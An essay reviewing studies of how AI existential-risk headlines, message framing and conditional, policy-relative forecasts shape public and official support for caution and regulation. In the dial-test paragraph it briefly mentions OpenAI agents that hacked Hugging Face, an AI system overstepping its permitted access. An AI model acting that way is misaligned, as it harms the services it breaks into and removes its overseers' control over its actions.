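*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

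These experiments show that doom headlines can make people think AI is more dangerous, but they don't show that the headlines make people accept sacrifices to reduce the danger. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but did not report those results in their main article.

An audience survey shows how a probability that looks unconditional can include a condition. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares gave the talk.

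Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so they were estimating the risk without regulation. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates compared with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question without that assumption was 5%. They did not ask about the risk with regulation, so the survey can't show how much the audience thought a law would reduce the risk.

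Other studies measure which messages appeal to people most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about existential risk lowest, with children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction in between. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI risk, conclude that campaigners should concentrate on jobs and children. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might increase support for regulation compared with no message.

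The two kinds of message can also work together. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consulting firm Engagious ran with liberal and conservative men and women. A story that began with present harms, moved on to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophe worked as a case for safety guardrails with both sexes and both ideologies. Such tests record how listeners react to a message but don't measure what they would give up for the guardrails.

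*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a newer way to make a policy's consequences feel personal, in which people used AI to help them imagine how a distant risk could affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's account, this shifted their attitudes to science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and their attitudes to protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.54. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people may have had firmer opinions about it. If that explains the difference, the effect on attitudes to AI would probably be nearer the smaller figure, because AI also gets a lot of news coverage. Because the technique works by making a risk feel close, it could persuade people whether or not the forecast is accurate.

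### From the public to officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites less often than the public or AI experts. The experiments above mostly tested members of the public, often on what they would do about their own health or emissions.

An official who can adopt a policy has the self-efficacy that most citizens lack, so a forecast that names the policy might affect her more. But her advisers can estimate the risk with and without the policy, so she may need the conditional format less. The health studies are probably the weakest guide to her behaviour, because she would be spending public money to protect other people, not changing her own habits. The fatalism studies are somewhat more relevant, since anyone who thinks a measure is useless has a reason to reject it. The studies of AI messages matter to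 officials mainly through voters, whose support can make a costly policy easier to adopt.

Officials may also have trouble with more numbers. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues by practitioners in risk and insurance, claims that decision-makers are usually poorly equipped to use probabilities. The claim is based on experience rather than experiments. If it is right, two or three probabilities could confuse a minister more than a single one. A forecaster could reduce the problem by supplementing the percentages with expected deaths under each policy, which Imperial's Report 9 gave.

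An experiment could compare the two formats. Researchers would show one group of officials a single probability of catastrophe, and two other groups the same probability plus conditional forecasts of the risk with and without a policy. In one group's forecasts, the policy would greatly reduce the risk, and in the other's it would hardly reduce it. Each official would then say how much of a fixed budget they would spend on the policy. Higher average spending in the two groups given conditional forecasts would indicate more caution. If officials spent much more when the forecasts showed a large reduction in risk, that would indicate they were using the forecasts sensibly.

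*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) gives a reason to measure decisions instead of outcomes. The benefit a farmer gets from a forecast depends on that year's weather, so one trial can't reveal the forecast's expected value. Changes in farmers' decisions are easier to detect than changes in their payoffs. Researchers studying forecasts of AI catastrophe couldn't wait for outcomes anyway. Their main obstacle would be recruiting enough officials, since they would need about 400 in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

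### Why the branches might encourage caution

A policy-relative forecast names something that a decision-maker can do. A minister who hears only that the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 5% has nothing specific to consider. If she also hears that a crisis communications network would cut the risk by a quarter, she can ask what the network would cost. Harford asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or to avoid them. The LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a story in which everyone dies makes listeners feel powerless, because it leaves them nobody to rescue and no part to play.

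Citing the Seismic Foundation, the same post says public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years despite more warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Neither trend would show what the warnings achieved, because much else changed over the same period.

Campaigners can also attach a demand to a single probability of doom, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they call for a halt. This identifies a policy as clearly as a conditional forecast does. A conditional forecast also estimates how much the policy would reduce the risk, but that helps the campaigners only if the estimated reduction is large enough.

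Another argument is that conditional forecasts show how high the risk would be if nobody acted, which a single number partly hides because it allows for a response. Ord's estimate of one in six, for example, was half of what he thought the risk would be if people mostly kept ignoring it.

The headline understates the danger less when the response is unlikely. If Ruth's policy had a 5% chance of passing instead of 30%, her headline would be 9.6%, so showing the 10% branch separately would add little. The argument is therefore weakest for policies that governments are unlikely to adopt, which are often the ones that most need support.

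Publishing conditional forecasts may also make it easier to hold officials responsible. If a minister rejects a law after forecasters have said it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, journalists and a later inquiry can ask why she accepted the extra eight percentage points of risk. If forecasters had published only the 10% figure, she would not have ignored a warning about that decision. Expecting such questions might make a minister more cautious, or it might lead her not to ask for the forecast. Parliament could prevent this by having an independent body publish forecasts for the main options whether or not ministers want them. None of the experiments above tests how officials would respond to this kind of accountability.

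### How the branches can weaken caution

A company can reassure people by quoting the low-risk branch of a conditional forecast even when its conditions are unmet. It could lobby against a law requiring biological safeguards while truthfully saying that, with those safeguards, experts expect an annual epidemic risk of only 0.4% even if AI helps amateurs make viruses. Similarly, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists worry that publishing forecasts that allow for society's response might weaken the alarm that drives that response.

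Forecasters can partly address this by publishing both branches in the same sentence and saying which safeguards are already in force. Journalists may still drop the condition, as they did with some of the AI forecasts in autumn 2026. But a low headline number can also give false reassurance if the forecaster assumed, without saying so, that governments would regulate AI.

Whoever chooses the conditions can influence the decision even if every forecast is accurate. Suppose forecasters hired by an AI company put the risk at 10% without safety tests and 8% with voluntary ones. Voluntary testing then looks like the cautious choice. If the forecasters had also considered compulsory licences and put the risk at 4%, voluntary testing would look lax. A campaigner could exaggerate the benefit of a favoured law by comparing it only with "unimpeded" development, although some regulation already exists.

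The usual safeguard is to let people who disagree about the policy choose the options together, and to include current law as one of them. They can't include every option, because each one takes more of the forecasters' time. A headline probability doesn't require anyone to choose policies, but whoever asks for it still chooses the outcome and the deadline.

A forecast of a small effect can also discourage people. Suppose a testing law would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people from 10% to 9.8%. A legislator might think the law hardly helps and vote against it, although it would prevent 1.6 million deaths on average. If she had seen only the 10%, she might have supported it. Stating the expected deaths as well as the percentages would help her see how much the law would help. It's not clear how strong this discouragement would be, because the fatalistic article in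 Hayes and Clerk's experiment did not reduce support below the level among people who had read nothing.

Sometimes the discouragement is justified, because the forecast is accurate and an AI company would achieve little by stopping alone. But a forecast that covers only the company's own choice leaves out a treaty that binds its competitors too, which might achieve much more.

Finally, a sound forecast may support going ahead. After the wet-lab trial failed to show that AI helped beginners, for example, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk fell. A government considering an expensive restriction on the laboratory advice that chatbots give beginners would then have had less reason to adopt it. Going without the restriction would be less cautious but could still be the better decision, unless newer models help beginners more than the ones in the trial did. If slowing AI development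 would raise the risk, as some critics believe, accurate forecasts would also count against a slowdown. A campaigner who wants a restriction whatever its effect may therefore prefer to publish only the headline probability, because readers can't tell from it that the restriction would achieve very little.
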